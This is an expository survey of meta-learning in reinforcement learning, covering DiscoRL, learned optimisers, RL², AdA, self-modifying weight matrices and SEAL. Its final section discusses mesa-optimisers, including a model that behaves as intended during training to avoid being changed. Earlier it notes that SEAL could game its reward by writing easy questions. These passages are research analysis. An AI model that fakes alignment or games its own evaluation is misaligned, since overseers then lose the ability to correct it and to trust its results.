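Suppose an agent values its current state at 10. It receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state that it also values at 10. With γ = 0.9, it estimates the total reward, called the return, as 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so it has nothing to correct. The later test uses a reference discount of 1, which gives a return of 11. The squared error is 1, and its derivative with respect to the agent's estimate is −2. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the return, the derivative of the new estimate with respect to γ is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The meta-gradient is therefore −2 × 1 = −2, and a meta-step of 0.01 raises γ to 0.92. The next time the agent makes this transition, it computes a return of 10.2 and moves its estimate to 10.02, which is closer to 11.

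Over two updates, f₁ and f₂, the settings also have a delayed effect:

dθ₂/dη = (1 + ∂f₂/∂θ₁) × ∂f₁/∂η + ∂f₂/∂η

The last term is the direct effect on the second update. The first term is the effect on the first update, scaled by how much the second update depends on its starting point. In the example, the second update keeps nine tenths of the old estimate, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. A full training run has so many of these terms that computing them all takes too much memory. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues kept only the last term, so their agent ignored the slow effects of its settings.

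The method was tested on 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark, with an existing agent called IMPALA. Scores are medians across games, as percentages of human performance. IMPALA scored 144.4% with its original discount, γ, of 0.99, and 211.9% when γ was changed by hand to 0.995. An agent that tuned both γ and a second setting, λ, which controls how much it relies on its own estimates of later states, reached 292.9% with a reference discount of 0.995 in the outer loop. With a reference discount of 0.99, the same method reached only 221.6%, so changing this one setting, which people chose, made a difference of 71 percentage points.

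Self-tuning can also leave other parts of the agent out of date. An agent's value estimates depend on γ, so they become wrong when γ changes. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent's networks the current γ as an input. Without that input, an agent that tuned γ scored 183%, below the 211.9% of the agent that tuned nothing.

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to 21 settings. Its best agent, STACX, raised the median Atari score from 243% to 364%, and it performed better as it tuned more of its settings. Part of the gain came from extra training objectives, which helped even when their settings stayed fixed.

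Meta-gradients work only for settings that affect the result smoothly. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) points out that meta-gradients can't choose between two optimisers or two kinds of artificial neuron. Population-based training doesn't need a gradient of the score, so it can in principle search over such choices.

### From tuned numbers to a learned rule

In the same equations, η can also stand for the weights of a neural network that computes the update itself. MetaGenRL, introduced in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019), learns a loss function in this way. A network with about 15,000 weights processes an episode backwards and outputs a loss, and the agent changes its policy, its way of choosing actions, to lower that loss. Each agent also has a critic, a network that estimates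 how much reward an action will lead to. The outer loop changes the loss network to raise the critic's estimates for the updated policy's actions. In most of the experiments, 20 agents shared one loss network. The critic was trained with a standard, human-designed rule.

Kirsch and colleagues trained a loss function on a simulated running robot and a lunar lander, then used it to train new agents on a one-legged hopping robot. These agents reached an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO and 2,718 for TD3, which are both human-designed algorithms. A competing method that learns in context did well on its training environments but scored 5 on the hopper.

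The choice of training environments mattered a great deal. A loss function trained on the running and hopping robots scored only 18 on the lunar lander, compared with 187 for PPO. Adding two walking robots to the training set lowered the score to −148. Adding more environments is therefore not enough if they resemble each other and differ from the target, as expected from the theory of learning from related tasks.

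MetaGenRL still depended on value functions, the estimates of future reward central to most reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues tried to discover a substitute for them. In their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its action probabilities and 30 further numbers with no preset meaning. The learned rule is a network that processes the agent's recent experience in reverse order. It outputs how to adjust the probability of each action taken and what the 30 numbers should have been. These numbers have no direct effect on behaviour, so they become useful only if the rule learns both what they should predict and how to use the predictions.

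The outer loop learned this from 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. On grids not used in training, Oh and colleagues could recover the true value function from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from a standard method. The numbers also contained values for shorter time horizons, which a single standard value estimate can't provide. A version of LPG that used ordinary value functions did much worse on the training environments.

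LPG's training included no Atari games, yet agents that learned with it exceeded human performance on 14 of them. LPG did worse than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on Atari overall, but better on most of the training environments. Its Atari results improved quickly as the number of toy training environments grew. Some types of environment helped much more than others, especially one in which the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives much later.

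Training LPG's update rule was unstable because the best step size differed between environments, so the shared rule received contradictory meta-gradients. Oh and colleagues used a separate search to choose the step size for each environment during training, but chose it by hand for each new environment afterwards.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, published in *Nature*) applies the same idea on a far larger scale. Its agents produce a policy and two sets of predictions with no preset meaning, one about the current situation and one about each possible action. They also estimate the value of each action, in a form that people defined. The learned rule, called the meta-network, takes as input a short stretch of an agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings, and produces targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then changes its parameters to move its outputs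 towards those targets.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents perform, computes the meta-gradient by backpropagating through a series of their updates, and uses it to adjust the shared meta-network. When discovery ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

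The discovered predictions differ from ordinary value estimates. They often spike before large rewards, and they carry information about how varied the agent's later actions will be. Changing the predictions about later moments strongly changes the current targets, so the rule builds its targets partly from later predictions, as human-designed algorithms do.

The team discovered two rules, named after the number of environments used. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) summarises the results in the *Nature* paper:

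| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used for discovery | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) | Above published methods, without having seen it | Higher, but part of discovery |
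| Crafter (survival game, unseen by both) | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game, unseen by both) | Third on a 2021 competition leaderboard | Higher |
| Sokoban (puzzle game, unseen by both) | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero, the best method |

The Atari score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. It exceeded the scores of all earlier published rules, but it isn't a held-out result, because Disco57 was discovered on the same games. Results on the unseen benchmarks are better evidence of generality. The NetHack result stands out because the agent had no handcrafted subtasks or extra rewards.

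Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every benchmark in the main comparison except Atari, where they were about equal. This suggests that more varied environments produce a better rule. However, Disco103 also took almost twice as much computation to discover, about 123,000 core-hours compared with 66,000, or nearly the same amount per environment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of total experience. Either way, people can improve the rule by supplying more environments and computation, without a new idea about reinforcement learning.

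The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each. That is a small effort compared with years of human research, but few groups outside large companies could repeat it. The evidence also comes mainly from games with a fixed list of actions, so we can infer little from it about robots, whose movements vary continuously.

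Because the team released Disco103, outsiders could test it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a human-designed algorithm that became well known in 2015. The agents were small, trained for only four million steps, and read the games' memory instead of the screen. DQN scored higher on four of the six tasks, and Disco103 on the other two. These conditions were very different from those in which Disco103 was discovered, so the result doesn't contradict the published scores. It shows that a rule that is excellent at one scale can be ordinary at another.

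Gaspard also tried to remove the need for environments made by people. He used random neural networks as games, kept 16 in which ordinary learning worked, and trained a new rule on them. The rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the study, including six made by people. DQN still did better on those six and on all but one of the generated games. Training the rule used 616 GPU-hours and far less experience than DiscoRL, so it is unclear whether the random games or the limited training held it back.

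The update rule Disco103 has an internal memory that persists across updates. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested what this memory does in a simple game of catching a falling object. Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. With its memory intact, the rule performed well for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it performed well only from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with very small rewards, a use that emerged from the outer loop without anyone specifying it.

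Transferred memory can also harm a new agent. Luo transferred memory from an agent trained with large rewards to a new one with very small rewards. The new agent scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing, and 0.02 when Luo kept restoring the transferred contents. Memory from an agent with the same reward scale didn't cause this harm, even when it stayed fixed.

Another of Luo's tests shows how differences in stored experience can distort assessments of such rules. When the effects of the actions in the catching game were suddenly reversed, Disco103 outperformed DQN by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change. This advantage came from how long each agent kept outdated experience, because the two stored different amounts of past experience for reuse in training. With equal storage, DQN was ahead by 0.090.

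### Learned optimisers

DiscoRL determines what an agent should learn from its experience, but Adam, a standard human-designed optimiser, converts the gradients into parameter changes. A learned optimiser is a small network that does this conversion instead. Its inputs include a summary of each parameter's past gradients.

The largest attempt was VeLO, which Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022. According to *Celo2* (2026), training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months. It worked on many tasks without step-size tuning, but its performance declined on much larger models and on runs much longer than about 200,000 updates. This is a serious limit, because large models and long runs are where a better optimiser would save the most.

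Long training runs are a problem because the outer loop has to train a whole model to test each version of the optimiser. Researchers therefore use short runs, which favour optimisers that make fast early progress. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) moved computation from these short runs to the later stages of training, where learned optimisers tend to fail. They also had the optimiser learn partly from the updates of human-designed ones. The two changes substantially improved performance on long runs, including those training language models and image classifiers unlike the meta-training tasks, and meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours.

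Other work from 2026 found similar savings. With orders of magnitude less meta-training, Celo2 beat VeLO on large tasks and remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took only 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train, whereas tuning the settings of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for a single image task took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours. The learned optimiser was trained on classification tasks of 160 steps, yet it still worked after 250,000 updates and on a model about 10,000 times as large as any in its training. Over 250,000 updates, it beat Adam on one small language model and roughly matched it on another.

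These results make learned optimisers much more practical. VeLO's limits came at least partly from its design and training, since methods that need less compute have now overcome them. But matching Adam on a small language model is a modest success, and none of these tests used a model close in size to the leading AI models.

### Which way of learning a rule works best

MetaGenRL, LPG and DiscoRL store their rules in the weights of networks, which people can't easily read. Other methods produce formulas or code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several approaches on the same problems, which included replacing part of PPO's loss and replacing the optimiser:

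- Black-box learning trains a network to act as the rule, usually by evolution or meta-gradients.
- Distillation trains a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first.
- Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that imitates the network.
- Language-model proposal asks a model to write a rule as code, tests it, reports the score to the model and asks for a better one.

They summarised the results as follows:

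| Approach | New training experience needed | Speed of meta-training | Readability | Ability to handle complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Same-size distillation | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Smaller distillation | None | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposal | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

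Formulas were less readable than one might expect because the search filled them with unexplained constants. They also generalised no better than networks, contrary to an earlier suggestion. Code from the language model was the easiest to understand because the model generated a plain-language explanation of each proposal.

The language model's rules often did best on new environments. In the test on PPO's loss, they were worse than the others on the training environments but better on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. Another test used an optimiser with many unusual inputs, such as a measure of how inactive each neuron was. The search failed badly when it started from basic gradient descent, but starting from Adam produced a good optimiser that was very similar to Adam and ignored most of the extra inputs.

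This success also relied on some handcrafting, because Goldie and colleagues tuned the starting algorithm's step size separately for each environment, including the test environments, and the language model's rules used those values. The method also needs a good algorithm to start from, and they had none for LPG's unusual predictions. Each rule came from a single run of meta-learning, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The language model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so newer models may not have its trouble with complicated inputs.

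More recent searches give language models more freedom. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), models write complete training procedures, and an evolutionary process selects those that perform best across several environments. The resulting rules were competitive with established algorithms without having to use those algorithms' usual components, such as value-based updates.

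*RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from working versions of three standard algorithms and lets a language model edit several interacting parts. To save computation, it gives only promising candidates full training runs. The evolved programs learned better than the originals and solved some tasks that the originals failed to solve. Separate searches arrived at similar mechanisms, such as targets that change as training progresses, and some of these also worked on other tasks. This is better evidence of a general improvement than a high score from one search. However, a search's starting program is easier to beat than the best available algorithm. AI4AI-Bench turns this kind of search into a standard test for AI agents.

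Code is clearly easier to control than a meta-network because a person can read a change, remove one part of it and run the program again. By contrast, Luo needed a series of special experiments to learn what the meta-network Disco103 uses its memory for.

### One fixed algorithm for everything

Besides learning the update rule, people can reduce handcrafting by designing one algorithm carefully enough that nobody needs to adjust it for each task. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and trains its policy on sequences of events generated by that model. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and three-dimensional navigation. It was also the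 first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks.

DreamerV3 achieves this largely by making the learning signals similar across tasks. It compresses very large numbers, rescales returns by their usual spread, and keeps any one part of its loss from dominating the others. Fixed settings can then work for tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out, because they apply to performance averaged over all possible problems.

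Like DreamerV3, DiscoRL produces one fixed algorithm for many tasks, since its rule is frozen when people use it. Disco103's memory serves part of the purpose of the rescaling that DreamerV3's designers added, and Disco103 also relies on a compression formula that people wrote. The two approaches differ mainly in how people would respond if the fixed algorithm failed in a new domain. DreamerV3's designers would have to find out why and invent a remedy, whereas the DiscoRL team could add environments from that domain and run discovery again. DreamerV3's advantage is that people know what each of its parts is for.

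DreamerV3 is also the baseline that self-configuring systems have to beat. If a fixed algorithm already works on 150 tasks without adjustment, a learned rule has to perform better, or handle tasks that the fixed algorithm can't, to justify the resources spent discovering it and the difficulty of understanding it.

### What people still chose

In every one of these experiments, people chose the tasks, defined the rewards or losses, and decided how to compare one version with another. The other choices varied:

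| Experiment | Left to the system | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training on DeepMind Lab | 3 settings | Which settings to tune and their starting ranges, population size, and the rules for copying and changing settings |
| Meta-gradients on Atari (2018) | 2 settings | 19 listed values, 6 of them for the outer loop, and the reference values of γ and λ |
| STACX | 21 settings | 5 reference settings, starting values, the outer optimiser and a limit on changes to the policy |
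| MetaGenRL | The loss for the policy | The critic's learning rule, and the form and inputs of the loss network |
| LPG | What to predict and how to learn from it | 4 weights to stabilise discovery, and 2 settings for each new environment |
| DiscoRL | The same, with richer predictions | The agent's architecture, the value estimates, how to measure distance from the targets, and the outer loop |
| Learned optimisers | How to turn gradients into parameter changes | The form and inputs of the optimiser |
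| Language-model proposal | The code of one component | The starting algorithm, and a step size for each environment |
| DreamerV3 | None of the learning procedure | The whole algorithm, and how often to reuse past experience on each benchmark |

Letting systems control more of their own learning didn't steadily reduce the number of choices people had to make. STACX tunes 21 settings but has more hand-set values than the agent it builds on, although Zahavy and colleagues found that simple defaults were good enough for the new ones. Choices that people make once and reuse everywhere take little work. But self-configuration was meant to remove the choices that people must repeat for each new task, such as LPG's two settings and the step sizes used with the language model's rules.

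Some of the reusable choices had also been tuned on test data. Xu and colleagues chose the outer-loop values for their meta-gradient agent by how well it performed on six Atari games, then included those six in the 57 games on which they reported its score.

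## Experiments with networks that adapt themselves while running

A training program outside the agent applies a rule such as DiscoRL to change the agent's weights. Other networks do the learning themselves as they run, either in context or by changing their own weights.

### How an agent learns from its own history

Suppose an agent gets ten pulls per task on two levers. One lever always pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and the paying lever is on the left in half of all tasks. If the agent receives no information about its earlier pulls, it averages 5 per task, whatever its weights. If its inputs include its last action and reward, it can pull the left lever first, stay if that pays, and switch if it doesn't. It then earns 10 in half the tasks and 9 in the rest, an average of 9.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning over many such tasks therefore pushes the weights towards a policy that tries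 a lever and uses the result to choose the next pull.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, made this into a general method. The agent is a recurrent network, and it plays several episodes of each randomly generated task:

1. At each step, the network receives its current observation, its previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
2. It combines these inputs with its hidden state, the internal activity left over from the previous step. It then produces a new hidden state and a probability for each possible action.
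3. When an episode ends, the task returns to its starting point but the hidden state carries over.
4. When a new task begins, the program clears the hidden state.
5. An outer loop, which is a standard human-designed algorithm, adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all episodes of a task.

The outer loop optimises the reward from all episodes, so it reinforces early exploration only if the agent gains more reward in later episodes than it loses by exploring. After training, the agent learns in context and stores what it learns about a new task only in its hidden state.

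Duan and colleagues tested this on levers that each had a random chance of giving a reward. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, the network averaged 6.7 rewards, level with the best human-designed algorithm. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9. Random pulls averaged 249.6, and the Gittins index, a method mathematicians derived for this kind of problem, averaged 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed just as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out the better procedure, but the outer loop had not found it.

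On random decision tasks with ten states and five actions, the network beat every human-designed method with 10 episodes per task but fell behind the best of them with 100. Duan and colleagues think it did well with few episodes because it stopped exploring sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such a task.

### From memorising tasks to learning them

A network that does well on its training tasks may have memorised them. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) measured how many training tasks a network needs before it learns from the examples it is shown instead. They made each task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear map and shuffling the ten labels. A scrambled 7 might have the label 2 in one task and 5 in another. A transformer,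 the type of network behind most language models, then read a sequence of labelled images and predicted the label of each new image.

The network's behaviour changed in stages as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it memorised them all, and further examples didn't improve its predictions. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, so it improved only on those tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also learned from examples of tasks that weren't in its training, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

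The table shows how often several methods labelled an image correctly after 99 examples. Guessing would give 10%. Three of the methods had trained only on scrambled digits: the transformer, the LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) and VSML (an earlier learner with more hand-designed structure).

| Images | Transformer | Gradient descent | VSML | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 25.4% |
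| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% | 68.5% | 28.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 14.8% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 17.5% | 11.1% |

The learned procedure generalizes beyond its training images, but it is barely useful on photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues began by passing the images through a network already trained on photographs, so general learning ability doesn't replace knowledge of the domain, at least when there are few examples.

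The LSTM did poorly because it has much less working memory than a transformer, which keeps information about every earlier input. Everything a network learns about a task while running must fit in this memory. Kirsch and colleagues found that, across several designs, memory size predicted learning ability better than the number of parameters did.

Training also stalled for long periods. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply, so anyone who had stopped at 30,000 would have concluded that the method failed. Using one fixed assignment of labels for part of each training batch removed the delay. The network memorised that easy task first and then went on to learn generally.

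### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which applies the RL² approach on a much larger scale. AdA is a transformer-based agent that sees a simulated three-dimensional world from a first-person view and receives a goal as one of its inputs. Each task has its own rules for how objects interact. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. When the rules are hidden, the agent has to experiment to discover which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

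A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, the agent had between one and six trials at each task, drawn from a pool of 25 billion. The team tested it on 1,000 held-out tasks generated the same way and on 30 held-out single-player tasks written by hand. They scored only the last trial, so a higher score with more trials means the agent used its earlier experience.

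More trials raised AdA's score on over 80% of the generated tasks, and the gains continued up to 13 trials, although it had trained with only six. It typically tried different combinations until one worked, then repeated that one more efficiently. On the hand-written tasks, AdA improved within minutes, at least as steeply as human players did. The human players reported lag, so comparing improvement is more reliable than comparing absolute scores.

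This speed depended on a very slow outer loop. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at 30 frames a second, even if each step is a single frame. It also failed a task that people solved, in which one object has to be used as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in its training world. The held-out tasks were new but shared the training world's physics, controls and language for rules, so they provide good evidence of adaptation within that family of tasks and little evidence about tasks outside it.

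More recent general-purpose models have made such evidence harder to interpret. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) observe that large models increasingly show behaviour that once needed specially designed meta-training, and that researchers lack precise measures of whether this is genuine meta-learning. Kirsch and colleagues could separate learning a task from recognising it because they had generated every training task themselves, but nobody can separate the two as cleanly for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

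### Networks that change their own weights

A network has more room for learning in its weights than in its hidden state. A recurrent layer with 128 units carries 128 numbers from step to step, but a square matrix connecting those units holds 16,384. Schmidhuber's self-referential network uses this room by rewriting its own weights, and Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built a practical version of it in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*.

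Earlier designs used one network to write the weights of another, which left the weights of the writing network fixed. Adding a third network to rewrite the second only moves the problem up a level. Irie and colleagues use a single matrix W for everything. At each step, W turns the input into an output, a key k, a query q and a number β. It then changes itself:

v̄ = Wφ(k) and v = Wφ(q)

W′ = W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

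Here φ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, σ turns β into a step size between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors into a matrix. The key selects a value v̄ that W already stores, the query retrieves another value v, and the update moves the stored value towards the retrieved one. For example, if the key selects a single column, one stored entry is 2, the retrieved entry is 6 and the step size is 0.5, the new entry is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 4. Since W also produces the keys, queries and step sizes, each change to W can alter how W makes the next one. Gradient descent trains only the starting values of W.

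On a standard test of learning from five labelled images per class, the matrix scored 61.4%, close to the 62.7% of DeltaNet, a similar network whose writing part stays fixed. When the task changed partway through from handwritten characters to photographs, the matrix labelled 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet.

Irie and colleagues also trained one agent on six video games and tested it on new levels. The self-modifying agent scored 20.0 and the same agent with self-modification switched off scored 15.3, so changing weights while running helped. DeltaNet, which also changes weights while running but uses a fixed update mechanism, scored 18.6. The self-modifying agent's lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the spread between runs and test levels, so it does not clearly show that modifying the update mechanism helps.

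*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the networks of *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which use the same kind of matrix to learn a series of tasks. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduces Hope, which combines a small self-modifying module that has an elaborate learning rule with a larger memory that has a simple one. The memory updates its blocks at different speeds, so some of what it stores lasts longer.

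*VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying module to images. Its five linked memories control the stored content, the keys and values, the learning rate, and how much to retain. Unconstrained updates became unstable on images, so *VisionHOPE* adds a scheme to control the step size. The self-tuned step size had a similar problem on its second task.

### Training during use

A system can also run ordinary gradient descent on the inputs it receives after deployment, which is called test-time training. Since those inputs usually come without correct answers, the system needs a substitute loss. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, common choices reward a model for reconstructing its input, giving consistent answers to altered versions of the same input, or being confident.

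Training a network to reduce its own uncertainty is risky because it can become more confident in a wrong answer. If a two-class classifier raises the probability of a wrong label from 60% to 90%, its uncertainty falls from 0.97 bits to 0.47, and the training loss counts this as an improvement. A few solved examples of the task provide a better signal. For puzzles in which a solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another, researchers rotate and flip the examples to make more of them, train the model briefly on the enlarged set, and then give it the test puzzle.

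People still choose the training material and settings in that procedure. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let the model choose them. Their system, SEAL, works as follows when the aim is to absorb a new text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of things that the passage implies.
2. A training program fine-tunes the model on this list, which changes its weights.
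3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the reward.
4. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the program keeps the best one for each and trains the original model to write more like them.

The second and third steps form the inner loop, and the fourth is the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They then measured the percentage of correct answers on new passages, after training on either one passage or 200 together:

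| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's training material matched that from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. However, changing the prompt had a larger effect than the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4 without the outer loop. Two rounds of the loop then raised this to 55.6. The loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points across the five prompts they tried, but someone still had to find a good prompt.

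In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on grid puzzles. It selected among prepared ways of altering the examples and set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the part of the text to learn from. Of its 40 attempts, 8 succeeded before the outer loop and 29 afterwards. However, the model could solve all eight test puzzles with good settings, and a single configuration designed by people succeeded on them every time. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to pick workable settings, but not that it can fit them to different tasks, which is what self-configuration most needs.

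SEAL also forgets earlier material as it learns. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn eight passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined gradually but didn't collapse. The reward covers only the current passage, so the outer loop doesn't discourage forgetting. The researchers suggest penalising drops in performance on earlier tasks, which would make the reward more like a regression test.

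The method takes a lot of computation because each reward requires training and testing a model. One round took 750 such runs and about six hours on two high-end processors. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions, which would remove that limit but would also let the model influence its own evaluation. It could then earn a high reward by writing easy questions.

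### A controller that decides how to learn

In SEAL, people decide when the model trains and what kind of training it does. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that this reliance on people is the central weakness of current AI. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, copy another child or follow an instruction, and switches freely between these ways of learning. AI engineers instead fix the order of the training stages in advance. A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through reinforcement learning, and learns "essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

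One proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns by observation, for instance by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards. System M, the meta-controller, monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and controls where data go and which part learns. If predictions are poor, it might send the agent to explore. During rest, it might disconnect sensory input and train both other systems on stored memories.

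System M would not change during the agent's life. An outer loop modelled on evolution would select System M and the starting state of the other systems based on how well agents did over whole simulated lives. People would design by hand only the environments and the measure of success. This would require millions of simulated lives, with the agent learning during each one. Dupoux and colleagues report no experiments with their proposed design, and they think that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

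Their evidence comes mainly from humans and other animals. Infants look more at faces and at scenes of intermediate complexity, and sleeping brains replay memories while blocking most input and movement. Some AI methods already use parts of the idea, such as replaying surprising experiences more often or switching between quick reactions and planning. AdA's training adds some support. A curriculum that picked tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than random selection. A large version of AdA also did worse than a small one unless it began by imitating an agent that had already been trained. The choices of what to learn from and when to change the learning method clearly mattered, but people had designed the rules for both.

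There is also evidence against the need for a separate controller. RL² agents and AdA switch from exploring to exploiting within a single network that has no dedicated component for switching. DreamerV3 also does well with one fixed way of combining observation and action. Deployed models can learn in context, contrary to the claim that they learn nothing, though this learning is usually temporary. A network therefore seems able to manage how it explores without a separate controller. Nobody has shown that one can also decide well, over a long period, when to store new knowledge in its weights and which kind of training to use. The case for a separate controller such as System M is strongest for these decisions, but it remains untested.

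A fixed controller could make such a system easier to oversee. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals, and they suggest auditing System M and giving people ways to constrain it. That would be practical if System M were a short table of rules, as they propose. If the outer loop produced a large network instead, auditors would face the same difficulty as with the other learned procedures in these experiments.

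### Procedures that nobody wrote down

Undoing what a network has learned in context is easy, because clearing its memory restores the original system. SEAL's changes last longer, but its self-edits are readable text. The learning procedure itself is a harder problem because it exists only as weights. People know which objective they used to train it, but they can't tell from the weights which objective it follows when it runs.

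In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for good actions or plans according to some objective. Training selects the model for good results on the training objective, but the model's own objective may match that one only on the training tasks.

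The two levers illustrate this. Suppose that in every training task a lamp lights up when the agent pulls the rewarded lever. One agent learns to stay with the lever that gives rewards, and another learns to stay with the lever that lights the lamp. Both average 9.5, so training can't distinguish them. Now someone connects the lamp to the unrewarded lever. The agent that follows rewards still averages 9.5, while the one that follows the lamp averages 0.5. The second agent can still learn. It explores, finds the lamp and adjusts its behaviour to it, so better learning would only make it pursue the wrong lever more efficiently.

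These simple agents are not mesa-optimisers, because a habit of staying or switching involves no search. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about capable systems, including one that understands it is in training and behaves as intended to avoid being changed. Networks that rewrite themselves add a further risk, since their objective could shift as they run. Irie and colleagues cite the 2019 paper and warn that nothing guarantees that their matrix's changes to itself will preserve the objective it was trained for. The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals doesn't apply to the matrix, because it assumes that the agent evaluates each change with an explicit utility function, which the matrix lacks.

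Researchers have partly decoded some learned procedures. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. These components formed at about the same point in training as the models suddenly became better at using context. In the same year, von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified transformers trained on small regression problems can carry out steps very close to gradient descent on the examples in their input. In 2025, Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no built-in planner. They could read the agent's planned routes for the boxes from its internal activity, and could change its behaviour by editing those plans.

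The Sokoban result shows that ordinary training can produce internal planning, which makes the idea of a mesa-optimiser more than speculative, but it doesn't show that the agent's objective differs from the training objective. These successes also involved small networks or simple mechanisms. When Irie and colleagues examined the step sizes that their matrix generated for itself in the video games, they found values between 0.50 and 0.65 but could not interpret them further.

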